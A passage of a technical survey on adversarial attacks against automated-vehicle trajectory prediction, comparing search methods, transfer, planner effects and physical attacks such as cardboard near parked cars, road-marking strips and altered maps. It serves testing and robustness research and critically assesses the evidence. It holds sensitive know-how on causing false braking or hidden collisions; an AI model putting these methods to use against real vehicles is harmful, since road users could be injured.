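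Tan and colleagues tested two models on two urban datasets, with 100 scenes from each. Their targets lay on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the car's actual path, and the forecasts ended up 0.03 to 0.28 m from the targets. The method failed when a target required a much higher speed than the observed path could imply within the limits on changing it. With random noise instead of the search, the forecasts ended up 1.0 to 2.3 m from the targets. This comparison favours the search because it could move each position by up to 1 m, while the noise was at most 2% of the distance between successive positions, or about 10 cm at 10 m/s.

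### Following the gradient

Most white-box searches use projected gradient descent, which repeats two steps. The first changes the perturbation in the direction that increases the error fastest, and the second moves the result back inside the limits:

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_C\bigl(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta L\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_C$ selects the nearest permitted perturbation. (The name refers to descent because programs usually minimise $-L$.)

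Zhang and colleagues start from a random perturbation, run 100 rounds and keep the worst result. Finding the nearest permitted point is difficult when the limits cover speed, acceleration and jerk together, so they use the simpler shrinking rule described earlier. If the search proposes sideways shifts of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5 m under a 1 m bound, all four shrink by a third, to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 m.

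Tan and colleagues give each position its own shrinking factor. In the same example, only the last shift shrinks, to 1.0 m. This uses more of the permitted range, but shrinking the shift at one position also changes the speed and acceleration between that position and its neighbours. They list drivable paths as a goal for future work.

When the search alters acceleration and curvature instead of positions, it has to calculate how each control affects every later position. Cao et al. and Schumann et al. do this by backpropagating gradients through the bicycle model. An early steering change has a large effect on the path because it alters all the positions that follow.

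A gradient search can stop at a path that is worse than its close neighbours but not the worst overall, so its result is a lower limit on the predictor's vulnerability. A small error may only mean that the search was poor. In the left-turn tests, for example, targeting FDE raised ADE more than targeting ADE did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the FDE gradient is stronger because it comes entirely from the last step, where the error is usually largest. A tester should run several objectives and keep the worst path by the measure that matters.

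Tan and colleagues report that a 100-round search for one path took 13 to 19 seconds for GRIP++, the faster model, and about two and a half minutes for Trajectron++. Ten-round searches took 4 to 39 seconds and left the forecasts 0.08 to 0.36 m from their targets. These searches are fast enough for testing on recorded data but too slow to respond to live traffic, though Tan and colleagues note that an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance.

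### Misleading several forecasts in a row

An automated vehicle updates its forecasts several times a second, so a single wrong one may be replaced before it has much effect. To distort $P$ consecutive forecasts, each based on $H$ past positions, the search alters $H+P-1$ positions and maximises the average error over all of them. For three seconds of Apolloscape data, with $H=P=6$, it alters eleven positions.

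Causing large errors in consecutive forecasts is harder because the forecasts share positions. For the two-point predictor, the worst perturbation moves the latest position left and the previous one right. Half a second later, the position that was moved left has become the previous one, but repeating the perturbation for the next forecast would require it to be on the right. The car can only partly meet both requirements, for example by drifting steadily left, and it soon reaches the displacement bound.

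In the Apolloscape tests by Zhang and colleagues, misleading a single forecast raised ADE by 239%, while misleading every forecast for three seconds raised it by 142%. With the longer attack, the average sideways deviation fell more sharply than ADE, from 2.49 to 0.95 m, and the share of attacks with deviations above half a lane width fell from 54% to 22%. Single-forecast results therefore overstate the error a perturbed vehicle could sustain, especially for false lane changes.

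### Searching without the gradient

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that many trajectory prediction studies still assume white-box access, although most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders, and calls for more black-box tests. The available methods differ in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Main result |
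|---|---|---|
| Targeted gradient search (Tan and colleagues) | Gradients | Forecasts 0.03–0.28 m from the chosen path |
| Particle swarm (Zhang and colleagues) | Predicted paths, about 1,000 queries | Errors close to those of the gradient search |
| EL-Attack | Gradients of one model during training | 89% success on that model, 88% and 42% on two others |
| DTP-Attack (Li and colleagues) | Yes-or-no answers, up to 1,000 queries | False manoeuvre in 41–81% of trials |

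Particle swarm search tests a group of perturbations, called particles, at the same time. In each round, every particle continues partly in its previous direction while moving towards the worst perturbation it has found and the worst that any particle has found. Zhang and colleagues used ten particles and 100 rounds. On Apolloscape, the resulting errors were very similar to those of the gradient search, though the perturbations were larger overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar errors to the small search space, because a short history has few coordinates and the limits restrict those further.

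DTP-Attack instead fixes how wrong the forecast must be and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes that error. For a false manoeuvre, Li and colleagues require the forecast to deviate by an average of 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise. The search starts from a randomly altered path that already causes the required error. It then tries a random step that keeps the path equally far from the original, followed by a step towards the original. If the forecast error no longer meets the requirement after either step, the search tries a smaller step.

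In one example, the reported difference from the original path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 m within 24 queries, then more slowly to 0.29 m after 2,007 queries, about twice the 1,000 that Li and colleagues allowed in their comparisons.

The method imposes no vehicle limits during the search, but Li and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the final path also passes a check against the vehicle model from SA-Attack. The success rate was 76 to 81% for predictors without a map and 41% for Trajectron++ with a map. Both datasets have only two samples a second, which weakens this check.

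DTP-Attack raised ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. These figures depend largely on the chosen requirements, because the search stops increasing the error once it meets them. Li and colleagues found DTP-Attack more effective and more consistent than particle swarm search. However, they limited both methods to the range of perturbations in which DTP-Attack had already worked, which puts a method that relies on larger perturbations at a disadvantage.

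Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a forecast is 2 m off requires knowing both the predicted path and where the car actually went. An outsider sees only whether the automated vehicle brakes or steers, but a developer has access to both paths in its own tests.

*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce altered paths, so it needs no new search for each scene. An encoder compresses the car's path and surroundings into a few numbers, some of which represent the car's timing along the road and whether it is going straight or turning. The method alters these numbers, and a decoder converts them back into a path. During training, a second network pushes the compressed numbers towards fixed statistical distributions, which is meant to keep the paths natural. The training objective draws the false forecast towards a point in the lane ahead of the automated vehicle.

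Bai and colleagues trained the method against VectorNet, a predictor that represents roads and paths as connected line segments. They then tested it on VectorNet and two other predictors, TNT and Traj-LLM, which uses a pretrained language model. The high success rate on TNT suggests that a tester could prepare useful perturbations without access to the final model.

The error figures are less reliable than the success rates. Bai and colleagues report attacked ADEs of 4.77 and 4.24 m for VectorNet and TNT, but no unattacked errors for comparison. Traj-LLM has a baseline, and its ADE rose from 1.88 to 3.11 m under attack. Several of their ADE and FDE values for the older searches are also identical to those in AdvDO, even though AdvDO used different predictors and a different dataset.

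### The errors found in 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction models FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. They also tested a version of Trajectron++ that uses a map on nuScenes, making ten combinations of model and dataset. With a displacement bound of 1 m, the gradient search raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. The average deviation was 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise, and in 62% of the attacks the deviation exceeded half a lane width.

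The average increase of 167% combines very different results. On Apolloscape, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose more than fivefold, from 1.31 to 7.11 m. On the highway dataset, NGSIM, the ADE of GRIP++ rose 27%, from 7.29 to 9.24 m. GRIP++ looks robust there mainly because its normal forecasts were already inaccurate. A test report should therefore give the errors in metres as well as the percentage increase.

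Much of the effect remained at smaller displacements. With a 0.2 m bound on Apolloscape, ADE rose by 86% and FDE by 80%, and 27% of the attacks caused deviations of more than half a lane width. The increase in ADE was over a third of that at a 1 m bound, with one fifth of the displacement. The unattacked ADE of the three models averaged about 1.9 m, so the 86% increase is roughly 1.6 m, or eight times the bound. Some of these paths were not drivable, because the limits for Apolloscape were especially loose.

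When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scenes, the prediction error under attack did not change noticeably. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the effect on different cars separately. With AgentFormer, a predictor in which any car's past can directly influence any other car's forecast, ADE under attack was 8.12 m for the altered car and 2.03 m for the others. A tester can therefore concentrate on the altered car's path and reproduce the rest of the traffic only roughly.

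### Whether a path that fools one model fools another

Zhang and colleagues also applied the paths they had found for one model to the other two. About 90% of the transferred paths still raised the error, but often by much less. They divided the error on the new model by the error on the original one:

| Path found using | Applied to FQA | Applied to GRIP++ | Applied to Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
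| FQA | 100% | 43% | 17% |
| GRIP++ | 61% | 100% | 16% |
| Trajectron++ | 65% | 40% | 100% |

Paths transferred well to FQA and badly to Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Trajectron++ is harder to attack with transferred paths because it uses additional path features, which a search on a simpler model does not exploit. But when each search used the model's own gradients, error on Apolloscape rose most for Trajectron++, so it is not robust. The transfer scores also include each model's error without an attack, so they somewhat overstate the transfer.

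Cao and colleagues found transfer rates of at least 77% between versions of the same predictor with and without a map, and some transfer between AgentFormer and Trajectron++. But in the *STEP* experiments, paths made for another model sometimes made ADAPT more accurate. Because transfer can fail, the tester still has to run a search on the predictor itself, even if it withstands paths made for another model.

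### How much survives realistic limits

The large errors from 2022 came from a search that allowed some motion a real vehicle couldn't make. Cao and colleagues reran the search on 150 nuScenes scenes, first as published and then with corrected limits on vehicle motion. For AgentFormer with a map, ADE was 1.83 m without an attack, 2.34 m with the original search and 1.88 m with the corrected one. The correction removed about 90% of the added error. The other three predictor versions showed nearly the same pattern.

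Cao and colleagues' own search, AdvDO, raised ADE to 3.39 m without breaking the vehicle limits. Harmful drivable paths therefore existed that the corrected search had failed to find, so its result does not show that the vulnerability was mostly a product of unrealistic paths. The corrected search may have missed them partly because it shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one point breaks a limit. It also ran for 30 rounds, compared with 100 in the original study. The comparison is not entirely even, because AdvDO penalizes distance from the original path and may have used larger displacements.

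The left-turn tests by Schumann and colleagues separate the effects of the different limits more clearly. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds, and every search had a bound of 0.9 m. The last column below is the added ADE divided by the largest displacement in the observed path, with each averaged over all turns first.

| What the search could change | Largest displacement (m) | ADE (m) | Added ADE per metre |
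|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original driving) | 0 | 0.115 | – |
| Positions, freely | 0.770 | 4.045 | 5.1 |
| Positions, within statistical limits | 0.714 | 3.073 | 4.1 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 0.841 | 1.030 | 1.1 |
| The same, with the future also limited | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.9 |
| The same, but aimed at FDE | 0.459 | 0.581 | 1.0 |

Restricting the search to feasible controls left 23% of the added prediction error. Only 3% remained when the car also had to be able to continue its original turn, or 12% with the more effective FDE objective.

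The last column suggests that even these remainders overstate the predictor's mistakes. ADE compares the forecast with the recorded future, which begins where the unaltered car was. If the altered car is half a metre to one side at the moment of prediction, a forecast that correctly continues from there, parallel to the old path, has an error of half a metre. Such a forecast would add about one metre of error per metre of displacement. The calculation is approximate because the largest displacement may not occur at the last observed position. Measuring the forecast against the altered future would be a better test, and Schumann and colleagues' method already calculates one.

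A wrong heading also causes less position error in a 1.2-second forecast than in a longer one. If a car wrongly appears to drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, its predicted position is off by 0.6 m after 1.2 seconds and by 1.5 m after three. The small errors in this experiment therefore do not rule out larger ones in the longer forecasts that planners use.

Later results show that the same kind of realistic limits do not always remove the vulnerability. In 2026 Schumann and colleagues again attacked Trajectron++ on the simulated left turns, now with a bound of 0.25 m, and ADE rose by only 0.19 m. With the same model and bound, ADE on the recorded roundabout traffic rose by the nearly 5 m mentioned earlier, about twenty times the permitted displacement.

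ADAPT showed the reverse order, with its error rising by 0.70 m on the left turns and only 0.12 m on the roundabouts. Ranking the two predictors on either dataset alone would have given the wrong order for the other, so a tester needs to run the search on the actual predictor in each kind of traffic where it will be used.

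## From a wrong prediction to a wrong manoeuvre

A forecast that is several metres off does no harm if the planner would have chosen the same path anyway. The planner may also react briefly and correct itself when the next forecast arrives, or it may brake far harder than one would expect from the size of the error. Some recent tests still evaluate only the predictor, so they cannot distinguish these outcomes. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, reports only ADE and FDE, and Li and colleagues mention harm to planning only as a possibility.

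### How closely driving follows prediction error

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, paired eight predictors with two planners. The predictors ranged from a simple extrapolation to an "oracle" that returned the true future. Each pair drove a simulated automated vehicle through 50 recorded scenes in which the vehicle had to interact with another road user. One planner considers only the most probable path of each road user. The other prepares contingency plans for several possible paths and postpones the choice between them.

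Even with perfect forecasts, the first planner collided in 12% of the scenes and the second in 2%. With the simple extrapolation, the rates were 18% and 4%, which is three more scenes for the first planner and one more for the second. The contingency planner's overall driving score stayed roughly steady until ADE passed about 1.3 m, and the other planner's score hardly depended on ADE.

The single-path planner performed worse when forecasts jumped between manoeuvres from one moment to the next, because it had to keep replanning. A perturbation that makes the forecast flicker between "cuts in" and "keeps lane" might therefore disturb the planner more than a larger but steady error. None of the searches described so far looks for such perturbations.

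Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, also found only a weak relationship between ADE and a combined measure of collisions, comfort and travel time over 9,059 recorded scenarios. They propose giving predictors credit for a wide spread of forecasts in complex scenes, where the planner must account for every plausible manoeuvre. In an attack, a false cut-in also widens the spread, so the score could rise while the driving gets worse.

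Both studies concern ordinary prediction errors. Errors under attack may matter more, because the search can push them towards the automated vehicle's path.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Planning-aware metrics count an error in a prediction more heavily if the automated vehicle's plan depends on that prediction. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, start from a planning cost $c$, which is low for good plans. In their simplest example, $c$ is a weighted sum of the distance to the goal, the control effort and two terms that rise as the automated vehicle gets close to the other car, one for the current time step and one for the next. They learn the weights from examples of driving.

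The gradient of $c$ with respect to a car's predicted positions shows how strongly the plan depends on that forecast. Let $g_a$ be the size of this gradient for car $a$, and $g_a^{*}$ its size when the forecast equals the car's true future. For $N$ cars, one version of the metric is

$$\text{PI-ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} w_a\,\mathrm{ADE}_a,\qquad w_a=1+\max(0,\;g_a-g_a^{*}).$$

Ivanovic and Pavone apply this weighting to two cars that meet head-on. Two forecasts for the other car have the same ADE, but one veers into the automated vehicle's path and the other veers away. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true future, so the weights are 1.33 and 1. The dangerous error counts a third more than the harmless one, which seems a small difference given that the first could cause a crash and the second would have no effect.

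The metric can also miss the worst case, in which a forecast puts the other car exactly where the automated vehicle will be. The closeness terms are bell-shaped, and a bell curve is flat at its top, so the gradient there is close to zero.

A more direct method is to run the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the car's actual trajectory, and compare the two plans. Ivanovic and Pavone reject this because the result depends on one particular planner. That is a good reason when comparing predictors in general, but someone testing a particular vehicle wants to know what its own planner will do.

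Cao and colleagues evaluated AdvDO with both planning-aware and ordinary metrics. The weighted average displacement error (ADE) rose by 40 to 53%, depending on the predictor, while plain ADE rose by 70 to 85%. Part of the added error probably mattered little to the plan.

### Fixed plans and repeated replanning

In AdvDO's *open-loop* planner tests, the automated vehicle makes one six-second plan and follows it to the end. In the *closed-loop* tests, it replans every half second from the latest observations, so each action affects what it observes next. An open-loop test overstates the harm from an error that the next forecast would have corrected. It can also miss harm that builds up when a small wrong move puts the vehicle in a position that makes its next plan worse.

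Other researchers use "open-loop" for tests in which no vehicle drives. Bouzidi and colleagues use it for comparing forecasts with recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scoring a single planned path without carrying it out.

"Closed-loop" is ambiguous too, because the other cars may either react to the automated vehicle or replay their recorded motion. Bouzidi and colleagues chose replay because it makes runs easier to compare. But a replayed car does not brake when the automated vehicle stops in front of it, so a real driver would have avoided some of the simulated rear-end collisions.

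### A false lane change and 12 m/s² of braking

In Zhang and colleagues' false lane change, another vehicle drives alongside the automated vehicle, and GRIP++ forecasts the other vehicle's path. Without a perturbation, the forecasts are off sideways by 0.18 m on average. A three-second perturbation that displaces the other vehicle by at most 0.5 m raises the average deviation towards the automated vehicle to 1.27 m.

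In the first three forecasts, the predicted path crosses the automated vehicle's own future path. The planning logic, for which Zhang and colleagues refer to Apollo's open-source code, then tries to stop short of the crossing point. To stop from speed $v$ within a distance $d$, a vehicle needs a deceleration of

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

The required deceleration here is 12 m/s², which exceeds both the software's maximum for normal driving and what ordinary tyres can deliver. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake this hard to stop before a crossing point only 4.2 m ahead.

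After Zhang and colleagues retrained the predictor to resist such paths, the deviation fell by 28% to 0.91 m, and the required deceleration fell by half to 6 m/s². At the same speed, halving the deceleration means that the crossing point is twice as far away, so a modest change in the angle of a forecast can greatly change how hard the vehicle brakes.

Both deviations are well below the half-lane threshold of 1.85 m. That threshold applies to an average over all steps of the forecast, and here over several forecasts too. The planner, however, reacts to the point where two paths cross. A steady drift that averages 1.27 m reaches about 2 m by the last step.

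The planner also has to keep a safety margin around the vehicle. Two cars 1.7 m wide, each in the middle of adjacent 3.7 m lanes, are 2 m apart. If the margin is half a metre, a predicted shift of 1.5 m towards the other car is enough for a conflict.

An attack may also exceed the threshold without changing how the automated vehicle drives, for example when it produces a predicted 3 m swerve away from the vehicle. The share of attacks that would alter the driving could therefore be higher or lower than the 62% that exceeded half a lane in the 2022 experiments.

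The danger from braking depends on the car behind and on how soon the planner recovers. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s when the automated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated vehicle brakes to a standstill, the driver needs a gap of about 27 m to avoid hitting it. If the planner releases the brakes after one second because the forecast has been corrected, about 13 m is enough. A driver following at 15 m, or one second behind, crashes in the first case and narrowly avoids a crash in the second.

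The 12 m/s² figure is the deceleration the planning logic would demand, not a measurement of a vehicle braking. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a false lane-change prediction in the LGSVL driving simulator, where Apollo 6.0's own predictor forecast the lane change and the simulated vehicle braked for it. This is stronger evidence that the prediction error affects the vehicle's driving, but it is a single demonstration, without a success rate or a measured deceleration.

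### False stops and late warnings

In the false stop described by Zhang and colleagues, the perturbation at one moment halves the length of the predicted path of the car ahead, and the planner slows down. They expect the result to range from a drop in speed to a collision, depending on the distance between the vehicles.

In the hidden lane change, the planner wrongly takes no action because the warning comes five forecasts, or 2.5 seconds, late. At 15 m/s, the automated vehicle covers 37 m in that time. If the merging car is 5 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 12.5 m before any braking starts.

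The average sideways error in this case was 1.22 m, again below the half-lane threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured the delay in the forecasts and inferred the hard braking or crash that might follow. A planner that also checks where the other car is now could react before the forecast changes, so the vehicle's reaction may be delayed less than the forecast.

### Crashes and road departures in 150 scenes

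Cao and colleagues also ran two planners on forecasts that AdvDO had distorted. The rule-based planner keeps the automated vehicle in the middle of its lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which optimises the path over a short horizon and can steer the vehicle out of its lane.

| Planner | Test | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Open-loop | 26 of 150 (17%) | Not possible |
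| Rule-based | Closed-loop | 12 of 150 (8%) | Not possible |
| MPC | Open-loop | 10 of 150 (7%) | 43 of 150 (29%) |
| MPC | Closed-loop | 7 of 150 (5%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

The rule-based planner collides more often because it cannot avoid a head-on collision. The MPC planner can, but it often leaves the road. In closed loop, it failed in up to 30 scenes, compared with 12 for the rule-based planner, so counting only collisions would wrongly make the MPC planner look much safer.

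Failures were much less common in closed loop, where the rule-based planner's collisions and the MPC planner's road departures fell by about half. Replanning may account for only part of this drop, because the closed-loop attack had to distort six forecasts in a row, which makes large errors harder to cause.

The main paper gives no results for the same planners without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these failures the perturbations caused. Bouzidi and colleagues' planners crashed in 12% and 2% of scenes even with perfect forecasts, in the same range as AdvDO's closed-loop collision rates of 8% and 5%. The scenes and planners differ, so this does not show that the attack had no effect. But if AdvDO's planners crash at a similar rate without an attack, that could account for much of the result. The number of scenes in which a planner fails only with the perturbation would be more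 informative.

The other cars in these tests replayed their recorded paths. In one illustrated case, the automated vehicle stops because of a false forecast and another car hits it from behind. A driver who could react might have prevented the collision. Cao and colleagues describe their 150 scenes as a subset of the validation set, but the whole set has 150 scenes. If they did select scenes, the rates may not hold for ordinary traffic.

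### A collision course predicted as safe

Schumann and colleagues reverse the aim of the false lane change, because their false negative collision attack hides a real collision course. Let $\tilde y_t$ be the perturbed vehicle's altered future position and $e_t$ the position of the automated vehicle. Let $\bar y_t(X)$ be the average forecast from the original history $X$, and $\bar y_t(\tilde X)$ the average forecast from the altered history. The search minimises

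$$\min_t \lVert \tilde y_t-e_t\rVert+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar y_t(\tilde X)-\bar y_t(X)\rVert .$$

The first term pulls the perturbed vehicle's real path towards the automated vehicle. The second keeps the forecast as it was before the perturbation, when the car was going to turn left without a crash.

Schumann and colleagues set the forecast at the moment when the automated vehicle can only just stop before the junction. They stress that the predictor is still wrong 1.2 seconds before a potential collision. At 10 m/s, the automated vehicle is then 12 m from the point of impact. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop, so it has about 0.6 seconds to recognise the danger. At 15 m/s, it has less than 0.3 seconds.

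The experiment cannot show whether a later forecast would come in time, because no planner received the forecasts. The automated vehicle in the recordings drove straight on at constant speed and never reacted. Many of the 72% of altered paths that were on a collision course might not end in a crash if the vehicle did react.

It is also uncertain how much the altered history contributed, because the observed path changed by only a few centimetres. A tester could find out by comparing the altered history with normal driving, each followed by the same late swerve.

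Schumann and colleagues judge a hidden collision to be far more severe than needless braking, which is convincing for a single event. If the car behind hits the automated vehicle after needless braking, both are moving in the same direction, so the impact speed is only the difference between their speeds. In the left turn, the two vehicles approach each other, and the automated vehicle may not have slowed at all. Needless braking could still be the more common problem, because a false cut-in can make the automated vehicle brake repeatedly without harming the other driver, whereas a hidden collision requires the perturbed vehicle to crash.

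### Systems that predict and plan jointly

A system that predicts and plans in one network may produce no separate forecast to measure, so a test has to score the driving itself. Wang and colleagues compared published results for such systems. Across seven of them, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the distance separating planned and recorded paths and the driving score in closed-loop simulation, though the figures they list give −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero. Across eight systems, an open-loop score that includes collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. This score is promising for quick screening, but the sample is small and none of the results come from tests under attack.

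Standard driving scores can also misjudge the harm from a false forecast. One common protocol for the CARLA simulator multiplies the score by 0.60 for a collision with a vehicle and by 0.70 for each case of driving too slowly, so two slow episodes lower the score more than one collision. The score in nuPlan, another simulator, drops to zero only for at-fault collisions, insufficient progress or leaving the drivable area, according to *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025). If the automated vehicle brakes needlessly and a car hits it from behind, the score may not count the collision.

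Several recent projects run closed-loop tests against a hostile nearby car. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) first records how a driving model behaves in steady traffic, then gives a nearby car a physically plausible path chosen to challenge that behaviour. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), the surrounding traffic responds to the automated vehicle at every replanning step. The evaluation also tracks how often any vehicle leaves the road, because a high rate indicates invalid attacks. *CriticalScenes* (2026) builds collision courses from ordinary driving recordings and uses them to test and improve planners.

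These projects look for dangerous interactions, in which the automated vehicle is right to brake or swerve. In a test of a false cut-in, the vehicle should instead carry on. Other kinds of attack have affected systems that predict and plan jointly. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of up to 50%, and *AD²* (2026) studies attacks on visual perception in closed loop. But there appears to be no published closed-loop test from 2025 or 2026 of an in-lane perturbation against a joint system.

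### Evidence from deployed vehicles

There appears to be no public record of an in-lane perturbation misleading a commercial automated vehicle on the road. The closest evidence comes from accidents in which ordinary traffic led to a wrong prediction. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the safety risk.

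The other case occurred on 8 April 2025, when an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered to the right, but the car simply slowed down and stopped. NHTSA lists 270 vehicles in the resulting recall, all of which had updated software by 17 April.

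The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph. The confidence matters as well as the error, because a planner that treats one forecast as nearly certain is less likely to leave room for another outcome. ADE and FDE do not measure confidence, so a tester should also record the probability that the predictor assigns to the false manoeuvre.

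## Small changes that enter through sensors, road markings, maps and training data

The perturbed vehicles in experiments so far exist almost entirely in recorded data, where a program can shift a car by exactly 23 cm. A driver would find such a path hard to follow on a real road, and would be right beside a vehicle that may brake or swerve at any moment. Zheng and colleagues say this danger may deter attackers from using the method. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to cause false forecasts, by altering what the automated vehicle senses, the map it uses or the data used to train its software.

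### A parked car that appears to pull out

In the cardboard experiments by Lou and colleagues, the other car stays parked at the roadside while the automated vehicle approaches in the next lane. The cardboard reflects a few extra laser points, which distort the box the detector fits around the parked car. In recorded nuScenes scenes, most position errors were below 1 m, about the size of the displacement bounds for driven paths. Heading errors were much larger, and the box sometimes pointed backwards.

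Lou and colleagues first tested which of a car's five past states affects the forecast most. They altered one state at a time, added random noise to the rest, and measured the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the automated vehicle's planned path, where a shorter distance means a greater threat.

| Altered state | Trajectron++ (m) | AgentFormer (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
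| Oldest | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Second oldest | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Middle | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Second latest | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Latest | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The latest state matters most in both models. Lou and colleagues explain that Trajectron++ processes the states in order and relies heavily on the last one. AgentFormer measures every position relative to the car's current position, so an error in the current position affects the whole history. But altering the second-latest state worked almost as well against Trajectron++, much as it would against the simple two-point predictor.

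This helps an attacker because the deception has to work at only one point on the road, whatever the vehicle's speed. A tester can use the same result by concentrating simulated sensor errors on the most recent positions.

The search made the parked car's predicted path cross the automated vehicle's planned path in 63% of cases, using up to 2,000 queries to the driving software. The parked car never moves, so there is no collision, although Lou and colleagues call this figure a collision rate. The planner's response is more informative. With only 100 queries, the search made the automated vehicle plan to brake or accelerate suddenly, or to change lanes, in more than half of 400 runs.

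In physical trials, a test car with a laser scanner drove past a parked Tesla with two sheets of cardboard beside it, each about the size of a small poster. Across two road layouts and two speeds, the planned path shifted by more than 1 m in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none of ten when the cardboard was placed at random. The sheets were in plain view, but a passer-by would have had little reason to connect them with a braking car.

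The test car collected real laser scans, but the researchers ran the driving software on them afterward, so the trials show planned braking rather than measured braking. The car travelled at 5 and 10 km/h, far below normal traffic speeds. When the cardboard stood 30 cm from its intended position, only one trial in five succeeded.

Software checks on the laser data gave mixed results. PercepGuard, which looks for bounding boxes that change over time in ways unusual for their type of object, flagged 4 of 400 altered scenes. A check for physically impossible changes of heading flagged 178. Running the detector five times with random parts switched off cut the collision rate from 40% to 18%, but added considerable computing time.

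### One wrong position or several

In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Yu, Han and colleagues looked for deceptions that distort five consecutive positions of the parked car, so that the effect lasts longer. They tested these on 50 recorded nuScenes scenes but did not run a physical trial.

| Forecast | Single-point method | Multi-frame method |
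|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s before the target point | 26% | 38% |
| 1.0 s before | 10% | 58% |
| 0.5 s before | 24% | 52% |
| At the target point | 42% | 64% |

The table gives the share of scenes in which the parked car's predicted path conflicts with the automated vehicle's plan, assuming two samples a second. The advantage across all four forecasts is better evidence than the 64% alone, because each of the 50 scenes counts for two percentage points and the final figure varied between 44% and 68% with the size of the search, without a clear trend.

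Yu and colleagues also report that the single-point method fails if the automated vehicle passes just 10 cm from the expected position. The average distance between the two paths then rose to 10.3 m, more than the 8.9 m without any attack. This is hard to reconcile with the physical trials, in which the single-point method still succeeded in five of ten attempts after the test car had moved a metre to one side. The two studies used different scenes and different measures of success, and ten trials are few, but the recorded data alone are not enough reason to dismiss the simpler method.

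The multi-frame method lost most of its advantage over the single-point method on AgentFormer, a predictor that neither search had used. It caused a conflict in 26% of scenes, compared with 28% for the single-point method, and changed the automated vehicle's plan by an average of 1.7 m, compared with 1.4 m.

### Narrow strips on the road

Road markings can mislead a vehicle even when no other car is nearby. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues, including researchers from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, tested a Tesla Model S running 2018 Autopilot software. In physical tests, the lane detector identified a single white strip 1 cm wide as a lane line. At a crossroads, where the real lines stop, small markings led the car in auto-steer mode into the oncoming lane, 5.1 m from its correct course.

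The detector made the error because it was so sensitive to faint lines. Worn or dirty lane markings can also be faint, so a less sensitive detector would miss some of them. There is a similar trade-off in how sensitive trajectory predictors are to small sideways drifts.

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not react in time. At about 40 km/h, they calculate, the car takes 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, while drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to respond to a surprise. But even if the car accelerated sideways the whole time, covering that distance would take

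$$a=\frac{2\times5.1}{0.918^2}\approx12\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. At a still vigorous 4 m/s², the car would need 1.6 seconds, and longer if it also had to straighten up. An attentive driver would therefore have had some time to intervene, though perhaps not enough to stay out of the oncoming lane.

They describe the strips as hardly noticeable to people. They measure visibility by adding up the extra brightness in the camera image, which is a sensible target for a search but can't replace asking drivers what they saw.

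Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour and replied that drivers must pay full attention in auto-steer mode. It did not mention a plan to fix the problem. The experiment is too old to be evidence about Tesla's current software. Some newer research systems choose a path directly from camera images, without a separate lane detector, but in tests, small changes to the images have caused errors in these systems too.

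### An altered map

In their map experiments, Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker could change the predictor's map on the server the vehicle downloads it from. They tested two models that take the map as an image and two that take it as a list of points along each lane.

The perturbations to the image maps either changed every pixel by at most 3% of its range or switched up to 50 pixels on or off in a 100-by-100 image. Those to the lists moved the lane points by at most one unit, presumably a metre. Nobody outside the vehicle would see anything unusual.

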